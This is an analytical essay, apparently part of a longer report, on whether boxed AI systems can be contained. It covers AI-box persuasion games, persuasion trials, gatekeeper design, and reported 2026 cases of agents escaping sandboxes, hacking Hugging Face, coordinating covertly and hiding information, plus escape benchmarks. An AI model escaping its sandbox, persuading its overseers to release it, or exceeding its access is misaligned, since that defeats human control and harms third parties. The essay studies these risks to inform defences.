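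An AI that discovered a useful effect would still have to produce it. Even if the idea behind the Alcubierre drive is sound, the drive appears to require large amounts of negative energy, which nobody knows how to make, and a computer in a concrete wall has only its processor, its memory and a capped power supply. It is somewhat reassuring that people have run enormous numbers of computers without noticing any effect that needs new physical laws to explain it, though normal programs don't search for unusual patterns of activity as Thompson's experiment did.

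The critic was right that an effect can matter even if no one is listening for it. But to escape, the AI would have to change something useful outside, such as the contents of another computer, and a faint push on some atoms wouldn't do that. It would probably also have to make the change without seeing where that computer was or whether the attempt had worked.

The product can't be larger than its smallest factor, so a strong argument against any one requirement is enough to make escape by that effect unlikely. But the chance that at least one of many effects would work could still be higher than the chance for any one of them. Greater intelligence mainly helps an AI find effects, which is the part the critic stressed. It does much less to change what a small, sealed machine can physically produce, which is where Cohen's case is strongest.

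An AI would also have little reason to look for new physics if it had an easier way out. The critic suggested that influencing the operator would be easier.

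## Persuasion and the people who control the box

Physical barriers can't stop an AI from influencing its operator, who reads its output and can release it. The evidence on how well people resist such persuasion comes from a role-playing game that began in 2002 and from large randomised trials of AI persuasion. Neither involved a trained gatekeeper facing an AI that the gatekeeper believed to be dangerous.

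### Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments

People often told Yudkowsky that developers could keep an AI in sealed hardware until they were sure it was safe, and that nothing it typed could make them release it early. He thought a mind far smarter than ours would persuade them to let it out. To test this, he offered to play the AI while the other person played the gatekeeper.

Yudkowsky lists two games from 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. The players met in a private text channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper kept the AI in. Both gatekeepers released it. After the second game he wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to try again:

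- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse for any reason or for none.
- The AI player can't offer or threaten anything real, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses release. A trick doesn't count.
- One gatekeeper has the sole power to decide and can't talk to friends during the game.
- The AI player decides what any test of the imaginary AI would find.
- Neither player reveals anything but the result, unless both agree.

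Yudkowsky wanted the winning argument kept secret so that readers couldn't see it and decide it would never have worked on them. Because of that secrecy, nobody can tell whether the argument would work with a real box or worked only because this was a game.

He later played three more games, which he describes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Overall, he was released in three of his five games.

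His first two opponents had said they couldn't imagine what even a superhuman AI could say to persuade them, while the later ones seemed to him merely curious. The later opponents also had far more money to lose, and the only one of them who released him had intended to ignore the money. This fits the idea that real stakes make gatekeepers firmer, but five games are too few to rule out chance.

### Later games

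Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, played the AI in four published games in 2013 and won one of them. Tuxedage reported that win in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*; the other win in the title came from a game Tuxedage played as the gatekeeper. A third party read the log of the game Tuxedage won as the AI and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Someone later asked that game's gatekeeper whether releasing the AI had been the right decision, and after some thought the gatekeeper said no.

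*AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports two later games that Tuxedage lost while playing the AI. The gatekeepers paid $300 each to play, with another $750 at stake if they released the AI. Beforehand, one put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2% and the other at less than 1%, while Tuxedage estimated his own chances at 90% and 85%. Both gatekeepers said afterward that they had come close to giving in, and that they now thought Tuxedage would beat an average person at least 80% of the time. One concluded that failing to think of a convincing argument is a terrible way to estimate how likely you are to hear one.

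Other players have reported single games. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a game that ended in release. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), datawitch had been certain of winning but released the AI after about four hours. In that game, no money was at stake and the two players lived together. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost.

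| Published account | Games | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's later games for higher stakes | 3 | 1 |
| Tuxedage as the AI, 2013 | 4 | 1 |
| Tuxedage as the gatekeeper, 2013 | 1 | 0 |
| pinkgothic, 2015 | 1 | 1 |
| datawitch, 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 6 |

### Why the games give no rate

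The games do show that text alone can persuade a person who has firmly decided to refuse. Several people who were sure they would refuse gave in to a human opponent within a few hours. If human persuasion is sometimes enough, nobody should assume that a gatekeeper's resolve will hold against a much more persuasive AI.

Six releases in thirteen games is a rate of 46%, but that is not a reliable estimate of the chance of release. Even if Yudkowsky's five games had been a fair sample, their three releases would fit any true rate from about 15% to 95%. The sample was not fair, because the players chose themselves and each other. People also have more reason to write up a surprising release than a dull refusal, and one comment on datawitch's account raised publication bias. At least two commenters there mentioned having won as gatekeeper, and adding two refusals lowers the rate to 40%. If players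 had published every release but only one refusal in ten, the full record would be 6 releases in 76 games, or about 8%.

Commenters also pointed out that a gatekeeper could agree to pretend to be persuaded, perhaps to make others take AI risk more seriously. One suggested that a trusted third party read each log and report only whether this had happened. That would address cheating, but it wouldn't show whether the winning arguments depended on the game. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

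Some differences between the game and a real box make the gatekeeper more likely to release the AI in the game, and others make it less likely. A gatekeeper in the game knows that releasing the AI will harm nobody, which makes it easier to give in. The gatekeeper also has to decide alone and on the spot, whereas a real one could think it over for a night and ask colleagues, as a commenter on one of the games pointed out. On the other hand, datawitch argued that the AI player has only a couple of hours, can't win by trickery and isn't superintelligent. A real gatekeeper might do the job for eight hours a day. There is no way to tell from the games whether a real gatekeeper would be more or less likely to give in overall.

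Another commenter compared boxing to prison, where inmates talk to staff all day and almost never get anyone to let them out. A reply pointed to several real escapes, including two alerts about prisoners who had slipped away from their escorts in one hospital system. The comparison is useful because guards have colleagues, procedures and doors that one person may not be able to open, all of which the game rules out. But prisoners aren't much better at persuasion than their guards, so their record may not apply to an AI that is.

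### Controlled trials of AI persuasion

Randomised trials avoid most of the sampling problems. Researchers randomly assign people to talk with an AI, a human persuader or nobody, and compare the groups. The recent trials use real AI systems instead of a human playing the AI, though participants face much smaller requests than opening a box.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,242 people. Some earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Others earned money by persuading the quiz takers to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. In a separate group, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the persuading. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful.

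Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In the first, some people chatted with an AI that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Others watched a 30-to-60-second campaign-style video making the same case. All the models were more persuasive than the video, although the conversations lasted about seven turns and took much longer.

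*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with the strongest human persuaders tested so far. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

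| Trial | Outcome | AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Answers that matched the persuader's aim | 67.5% | 59.9%, paid persuaders |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Rise in the share who supported the tuition policy | 20 points | 13.5 points, short video |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | Shift on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat | about 13 points | 8.3 points, elite debaters |
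| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Extra pence given out of £1, compared with a neutral chat | 21p | 7p, professional canvassers |

In the first two of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, no individual did better than the AI's average. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the same AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap to about 4 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half. Its normal replies were nearly 300 words long and took less than a second.

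Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came largely from how many factual claims the AI could make. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits, and across the groups, the number of claims was closely related to how far opinions moved. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. They were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether a small or large share of the partner's claims was inaccurate.

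By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants, found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. However, its literature search ended in May 2025, and most of its twelve comparisons used models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families. In seven of the comparisons, people read a single message and had no conversation. The newer trials test stronger models in longer exchanges, so they are better evidence about current AI systems.

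Even so, the effect depends on the model and the topic. Liu and colleagues repeated their quiz with DeepSeek v3 and found that it had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first study. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers instructed a model to manipulate people and tracked what they did with money. The instruction had a clear effect on financial decisions but not on decisions about health or public policy.

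### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

These results don't give the probability that a gatekeeper would release the AI. A shift of 13 points can turn an undecided person into a mild supporter, but a gatekeeper whose willingness to open the box starts at 5 out of 100 would only reach 18. The participants also had no duty to keep their opinions, no training in resisting persuasion, and no colleague watching. They lost nothing by changing their minds, except for the donors, who gave up at most a pound.

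However, a small average effect wouldn't prove that every gatekeeper would resist persuasion. Some people change their minds much more than the average, and a contained AI may need to persuade only one of them. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders. Nobody has shown that attitudes to a security rule are equally easy to change.

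The quiz is a closer match in one respect, because the quiz takers lost money when they followed bad advice. They got 70% of the answers right alone, but only 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer, which is barely better than tossing a coin. The quiz takers were unsure about these questions. Gatekeepers who know the rule is never to release the AI also have to make uncertain judgements, such as whether a piece of code is safe to run or whether a test result shows that the AI can have more access. A gatekeeper could make a serious mistake on one of these questions without deciding to break a rule.

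People learned to resist Claude, whose advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. When quiz takers had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed it 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6%. The decline was clear only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. A gatekeeper would get few such warnings from an AI that was nearly always right.

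Persuasion also fades, but a release may be impossible to reverse. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections held months after a conversation, but in a box the effect has to last only until someone opens it. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage regretted it only after losing the game.

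### Attachment to AI systems

A person can also side with an AI without hearing an argument for its release. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing its chatbot LaMDA, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient and that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google rejected his conclusion, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and dismissed him in July. LaMDA never left Google's control, but the case shows that someone with inside access may break an employer's rules out of concern for an AI, even one far weaker than today's.

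In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who treated the older model as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. *abramdemski's shortform* describes this as a real case of an AI resisting shutdown, through users whose priorities it had changed. The facts don't require that reading, since customers also campaign for discontinued cars and soft drinks, and companies have commercial reasons to listen to them. The case is evidence that many people can come to want a model back, but not that the model was trying to make them want this.

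If a gatekeeper releases an AI because they have grown fond of it through its answers, the release counts as an escape whether or not the AI planned it. This risk presumably grows with the hours a gatekeeper spends in conversation, but the chats in the trials lasted 14 minutes, so they provide little evidence about the effect of longer contact.

### Release without manipulation

An AI may get out without influencing anyone. Kaj Sotala, who has written at length about ways AI could cause a catastrophe, argues that containment works only while the people in charge want to keep the AI contained. Even if a cautious group built a perfect box and used it faithfully, another group could build a similar AI and release it on purpose, so successful containment might not lead to a safe outcome.

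An AI's owners could have financial reasons to let it out of the box. They earn more from an AI that can act than from one that only answers questions, and a company that keeps its AI boxed may lose customers to one that doesn't. One commenter on datawitch's account thought it silly, in retrospect, to have expected companies to keep their systems isolated, since they pay for their research by connecting those systems to email, calendars and devices. datawitch agreed that companies don't even try, noting that OpenAI and Google had given their AI systems internet access within months of launching them.

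Compassion is another motive for releasing an AI. In the discussion of Tuxedage's win, one commenter said it would be immoral to lock up an uploaded human mind or anything reasonably equivalent. People who believed an AI was conscious could reach the same view without any prompting. Others, like Chalmers, might see no good reason to confine an AI they believed was benign.

A deliberate release of this sort is an escape only if the AI's answers brought it about, which is hard to judge. An AI that does excellent work for a year gives its owners a good reason to widen its access, but an AI with hidden aims might do exactly the same work as one with none.

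The risk to the world depends on how many developers have such an AI. If ten laboratories each had a 95% chance of keeping theirs boxed, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 60%. But competition makes the decisions dependent, since one release gives the other laboratories a reason to follow.

Some researchers reply that nobody working seriously on oracles expects a box to work permanently. They see a safe oracle as a way to get enough help to reach a good outcome before someone else releases a dangerous AI. Sotala accepted that researchers might well think this, but objected that the best-known papers on containment discuss only whether a box can contain an AI. The plan depends on speed as well as security, and a box that is safe because its output is tiny may not give its owners enough help in time.

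### Arrangements for gatekeepers

Appointing several gatekeepers can make it harder for an AI to persuade its way out, depending on how they make decisions. Yudkowsky listed committees among the variants of his game that others might try, but he didn't test them. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, independently of the others. If all three members of a committee must agree to open the box, the chance of release is 0.1%. If any one of them can open it alone, the chance is about 27%, which is worse than with a single gatekeeper.

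Gatekeepers' decisions are also probably not independent, because an argument that works on one expert may work on others with similar training. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI has an argument that persuades everybody, and that otherwise it has an independent 5% chance of persuading each gatekeeper. If every gatekeeper must agree to release it, the chance of release is nearly 10% with one gatekeeper and just over 5% with three, and adding more barely reduces it further. Choosing people with different backgrounds and letting some of them see only written summaries would help more, though colleagues who work together every day also influence one another.

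A second safeguard is to give the person who talks to the AI no means of opening the box, and to keep anyone who can open it from talking to the AI. Yudkowsky's rules deliberately leave out the case where an AI persuades a night janitor with a phone, but a real design has to cover everyone with physical access, whatever their authority. The people who can open the box would still have to rely on somebody's account of what the AI said, and someone the AI had persuaded could pass on its case in good faith. The AI would at least be working through a human, without its usual speed.

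Designers can also limit the AI's contact with the people who control the box. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, making the AI's replies shorter and slower removed its whole advantage over coached debaters. But the AI was still as persuasive as the debaters, who had moved people by almost 10 points. Narrower outputs, such as a choice from a short list, would leave much less room for argument. The strictest limit would be Babcock and colleagues' ban on two-way conversation with a highly intelligent AI. Each of these limits also makes the AI less useful for work that requires discussion.

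Another option is to require a delay between a decision to widen access and the change itself. Gatekeepers would have time to sleep on the decision and get a second opinion, which the game forbids, and could reverse it if they changed their minds. The right length for the delay is unclear. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions straight after the conversation and again months later, so their results don't show how much of the effect remains after a day or a week.

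Training may also help. One gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage thought there was a large chance they would have lost without Tuxedage's earlier posts about the game. Secrecy protects the point Yudkowsky was making, but this one case suggests it would be the wrong policy for people preparing to guard a real system, who would want to study every recorded failure. Training shouldn't make them feel immune, though, given how confident some of the losing gatekeepers were.

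All these arrangements bind the staff but not the owners. A company that requires three signatures can change the rule to two, replace a reluctant signatory, or decide the product no longer needs a box. An outside body with a veto could make this harder, but its members would also be gatekeepers, and they would depend on the company for much of what they knew about the AI.

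## How real sandboxes have held so far

In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, and two research teams measured how models behave in faulty sandboxes. These incidents and studies are better evidence than role-play of how real sandboxes fail. But they involve agents with tools, often in sandboxes that were weak or open, so they don't directly show how likely a carefully closed sandbox is to hold.

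### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package service that was connected to the internet. In July, agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

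According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's analysis, which found roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. OpenAI had tested the sandbox's barrier, but the agents broke through it, although nobody had told them to.

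Staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first get online through the package service. Around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents. They advise that the test doesn't need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes the package service. OpenAI takes it offline and repairs it. |
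| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents get back online. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and stop the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face incident. |

The alert that made OpenAI stop the test came eleven days after the agents regained internet access and nearly eight weeks after they first gained it in May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that agents were passing messages to one another, or what this implied.

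OpenAI also had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who traced the June alert to the agents let the test continue.

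Outsiders have checked part of this account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned message channel between 7 and 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at those seven days. Their review therefore didn't cover the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging how well the company monitored its sandboxes.

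The July repairs didn't end the problem. In September, Scripps News' *OpenAI discloses AI models tried to evade restrictions* (2026) reported more cases of OpenAI's systems coordinating, concealing information or bypassing restrictions during testing. Also that month, OpenAI paused some training of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

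### Test environments that nobody had closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each, Claude got into an outside organisation's real systems.

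Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about access. Claude's task was to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text, so it treated the real companies it came across as part of the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that any model was deliberately trying to escape or pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) draws the same contrast with OpenAI's case, since Claude didn't need an unknown flaw to get online.

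The explanation fits the start of each run better than the end. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, but kept going. It took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Harmful software that it put online ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this may reflect better behaviour in more advanced models, but accepts that three uncontrolled cases can't establish it.

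The earliest incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two affected organisations that the company could reach hadn't noticed either. Other laboratories may have had similar incidents that nobody has looked for.

BTW Media warns against treating one in 23,500 as a general failure rate, because the runs differ in model, test, configuration and date. The figure is also very weak evidence about closed sandboxes, since the six runs had no barrier to break. To estimate how often Claude leaves an open sandbox, you would have to divide six by the number of runs in which the sandbox was open, which could be far smaller than 141,006.

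Two other cases from 2026 differ from both of these. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape. It succeeded, then sent an unexpected message to the researcher in charge. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions online but didn't leave its sandbox, and the institute found no real-world harm.

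| Case | State of the box | Had anyone told the AI to get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Closed, then broken | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents, July | Closed, then broken | No |
| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | Never closed | No |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5, reported in August | Opened on purpose | No |

### SandboxEscapeBench: can a model get out?

The incidents don't show how strong a sandbox an AI can escape, because nobody chose the sandboxes to test this. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), mostly at AISI, built a test for it called SandboxEscapeBench, described in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. The test uses containers, a common kind of sandbox that shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on. The researchers deliberately gave each of the 18 containers a known type of weakness.

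The container sits inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a model that gets out of the container still can't reach any real system. The model is told to escape but not what the weakness is. It passes if it retrieves the contents of a file that exists only outside the container. No one monitors the container for intruders, so the model doesn't have to avoid detection.

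An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a security professional. The best models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, which include common configuration mistakes and take a professional less than half an hour. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of attempts. No model in the first round escaped at level 4 or 5. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

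Those limits were out of date within about two months. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five tries. It failed 14 of its 90 attempts, and in each failure its actions had made the sandbox unresponsive. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the attempt. But OpenAI's agents crashed the package service on 4 July and were back online four days later, so a crash protects people only if they find out what caused it.

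Some of the improvement may come from a larger budget. The researchers allowed the newer models 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt and the older ones 2.5 million. In the first round, each tenfold increase in budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many of those attempts cost only about a dollar. A model's failure to escape on a small budget is weak evidence that the sandbox would hold against a determined attacker with more to spend.

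Marchand and colleagues also told two models what the weakness was. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks. Much of that model's difficulty was therefore in finding the weakness. The hint made little difference to GPT-5 except on very small budgets.

While specialists were developing a test of models' ability to escape sandboxes, models found four ways out that the specialists hadn't intended. This suggests that ordinary developers will leave gaps too.

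The results don't show how likely escape is from a well-defended system, because the researchers planted the flaws and turned off the defences. A virtual machine is also a stronger barrier than a container, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends one as a minimum. But *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who tried an off-the-shelf virtual machine against OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model succeeded often enough to convince the tester that such a machine can't contain a modern AI with strong hacking skills.

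### Siren: will it try?

Anthropic's Siren test measures what models do when they could leave a sandbox but nobody has asked them to. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful for the task outside them. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the test used 26 sandboxes, more than 1,700 scenarios, and six models running without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The task might be ordinary software maintenance, with a useful file or password just outside the sandbox.

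The test distinguishes reaching outside from misusing the material there. Reaching outside includes failed attempts, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026). Misuse means using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow.

| Model | Reached outside, or tried to | Misused outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | 21–32% of scenarios | 0.6–1.6% |
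| Mythos 5.1 | | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5 | | 25.8% |

Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models are the newest of the six, so misuse fell sharply from one generation to the next. Anthropic hasn't fully established why, but 杨 reports that the company's researchers think training models to respect boundaries may have helped, along with other factors.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In five of the six models, the rate of reaching outside the sandbox fell by 23 to 26 percentage points when the researchers removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points. Describing the sandbox and stating its rules, including a rule to stop and report when something was missing, cut the rate by 68% to 96%. Giving the model a way to report weaknesses and checking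 each action before it ran also helped. With all three measures, models reached outside in no more than 3.7% of scenarios, and misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

A rule restrains only an AI that is willing to follow it, and a sandbox is supposed to hold one that isn't, so Faisal goes too far in concluding that clear rules do more than any barrier. According to 杨, Anthropic cautions that these measures don't replace correct configuration and patching. The company also warns that the percentages come from tempting scenarios and don't measure how often AIs escape in everyday use.

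### Why ability and willingness need separate estimates

For a single task, the chance of an escape that the AI attempts is

P(escape) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries).

SandboxEscapeBench prompts the model to escape, which pushes the chance that it tries close to 1, and measures how often those attempts succeed. Siren weakens the sandbox, which makes attempts more likely to succeed, and measures something close to how often the model tries. A model that tries to escape in only 2% of tasks and succeeds in half of those attempts will still escape in 1% of tasks.

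A model's willingness to compromise infrastructure can change a great deal while its ability stays the same. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models do this while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. Task difficulty matters too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Siren's written deadlines made little difference, but a task with no honest solution may have a much stronger effect.

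A model can also score low on a test of ability because it declines to continue. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its attempts on SandboxEscapeBench, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But in 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 also stopped before its budget ran out, often after raising concerns about permission, so it might have scored higher if it had kept trying.

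Multiplying the two factors gives the chance for one AI on one task, but the chances for a thousand agents are not independent. OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery made success more likely for the rest. Influence could also work the other way. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

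The best estimate to use depends on why the AI is in a sandbox. If a commercial assistant's past behaviour is well known, the fact that it rarely tries to escape is real protection. But when nobody understands an AI's aims, the rate of escape attempts is the least trustworthy number available, because an AI that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Designers would then have to assume that the AI will try to escape, and ask whether the sandbox would still contain it.

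### What Anthropic learned from containing Claude

Companies use sandboxes in their products as well as in test environments. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, compares supervising what an agent does with limiting what it can reach.

Supervision by users worked poorly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission at each step, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw, though some of the approvals were no doubt correct. An operating-system sandbox, which let the agent work freely inside a boundary, cut the number of requests by 84%. Anthropic's automatic checker misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

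The standard isolation software, which engineers have hardened against skilled attackers for years, was dependable, but the parts Anthropic built itself were weaker. In the case Anthropic treats as most consequential, an outsider showed that hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's files to a stranger's account. The sandbox worked as designed, because its rules allowed traffic to that destination. This resembles Lampson's problem of leaks through legitimate channels, and stronger isolation would not have prevented it.

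A model's good behaviour isn't always a safeguard. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that included stealing login details. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 attempts, because the request came from its own user and looked routine. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped it.

Anthropic also gave up some isolation to make a product more reliable. It first ran all of Claude Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, inside a virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, users had no assistant, so Anthropic moved the part that directs the work out of the virtual machine and kept only the code that Claude runs inside it. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be small. Business customers also complained that their own security software couldn't monitor what happened inside the virtual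 machine. Isolation that makes it harder for an AI to get out can also make it harder for people to notice when something goes wrong.

### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

Green's essay is about a dispute over whether better sandboxing would contain agents like OpenAI's. He presents himself as a referee, and both sides can cite facts he describes to support their arguments.

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was ordinary bad security. A team saw warning signs in May, but no action followed. When the package service crashed in July, OpenAI rebuilt it without patching an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Agents later used a flaw of this kind to gain more control over OpenAI's research systems. On this view, the answer is more careful engineering. OpenAI has since promised stronger isolation, constant automated attacks on its own defences, and monitoring of models'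 reasoning. If one of the most severe alerts can't be ruled a false alarm within 30 minutes, staff are expected to pause the activity that triggered it.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the incident implies. OpenAI's plan does go beyond containment, though, and includes training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

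Green makes a more specific argument later in the essay, in a passage that the software blogger Willison (2026) quotes. During test runs, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of software, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green asks readers to imagine people's personal AI assistants in place of those agents, and email or shared documents in place of the store. Harmful instructions could then spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. A sandbox around each assistant wouldn't stop this, because reading and sending messages is the assistant's job.

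Better sandboxing would probably have prevented the July incident. The agents needed the package service both to talk to one another and to get online. A test environment can supply software without a shared service that agents can write to, but that fix isn't available for an assistant that has to read its owner's email. An oracle is closer to the test environment, since it needs no contact with other AI systems. However, its operators could recreate the shared channel, for instance by pasting one oracle's answers into another's questions.

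### How far the record applies to a boxed oracle

These cases understate how well a sandbox would hold an oracle with a narrow output. The agents could run code for hours or days and often had some path to a network. A system that can only return a proof or choose from a short list has far fewer ways to escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had also removed safeguards and given their models hacking tasks, so the models were already looking for ways into other systems. Siren and SandboxEscapeBench used sandboxes with known vulnerabilities. Sandboxes that hold rarely make the news, so published incidents overstate how often sandboxes fail.

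Other features of the record make containment look more reliable than it is. All these models were well below superintelligence, and a reassuring result can go out of date within months, as the first SandboxEscapeBench results did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test. An AI with larger aims might have used its access to stay outside the sandbox, and it might have drawn less attention. These agents crashed a service and set off alerts, yet OpenAI took weeks to understand what they were doing. The record can include only escapes that somebody noticed. SandboxEscapeBench also does not test hardware side channels or attempts to persuade the operators, and persuasion is the main route left to an oracle whose other exits are closed.

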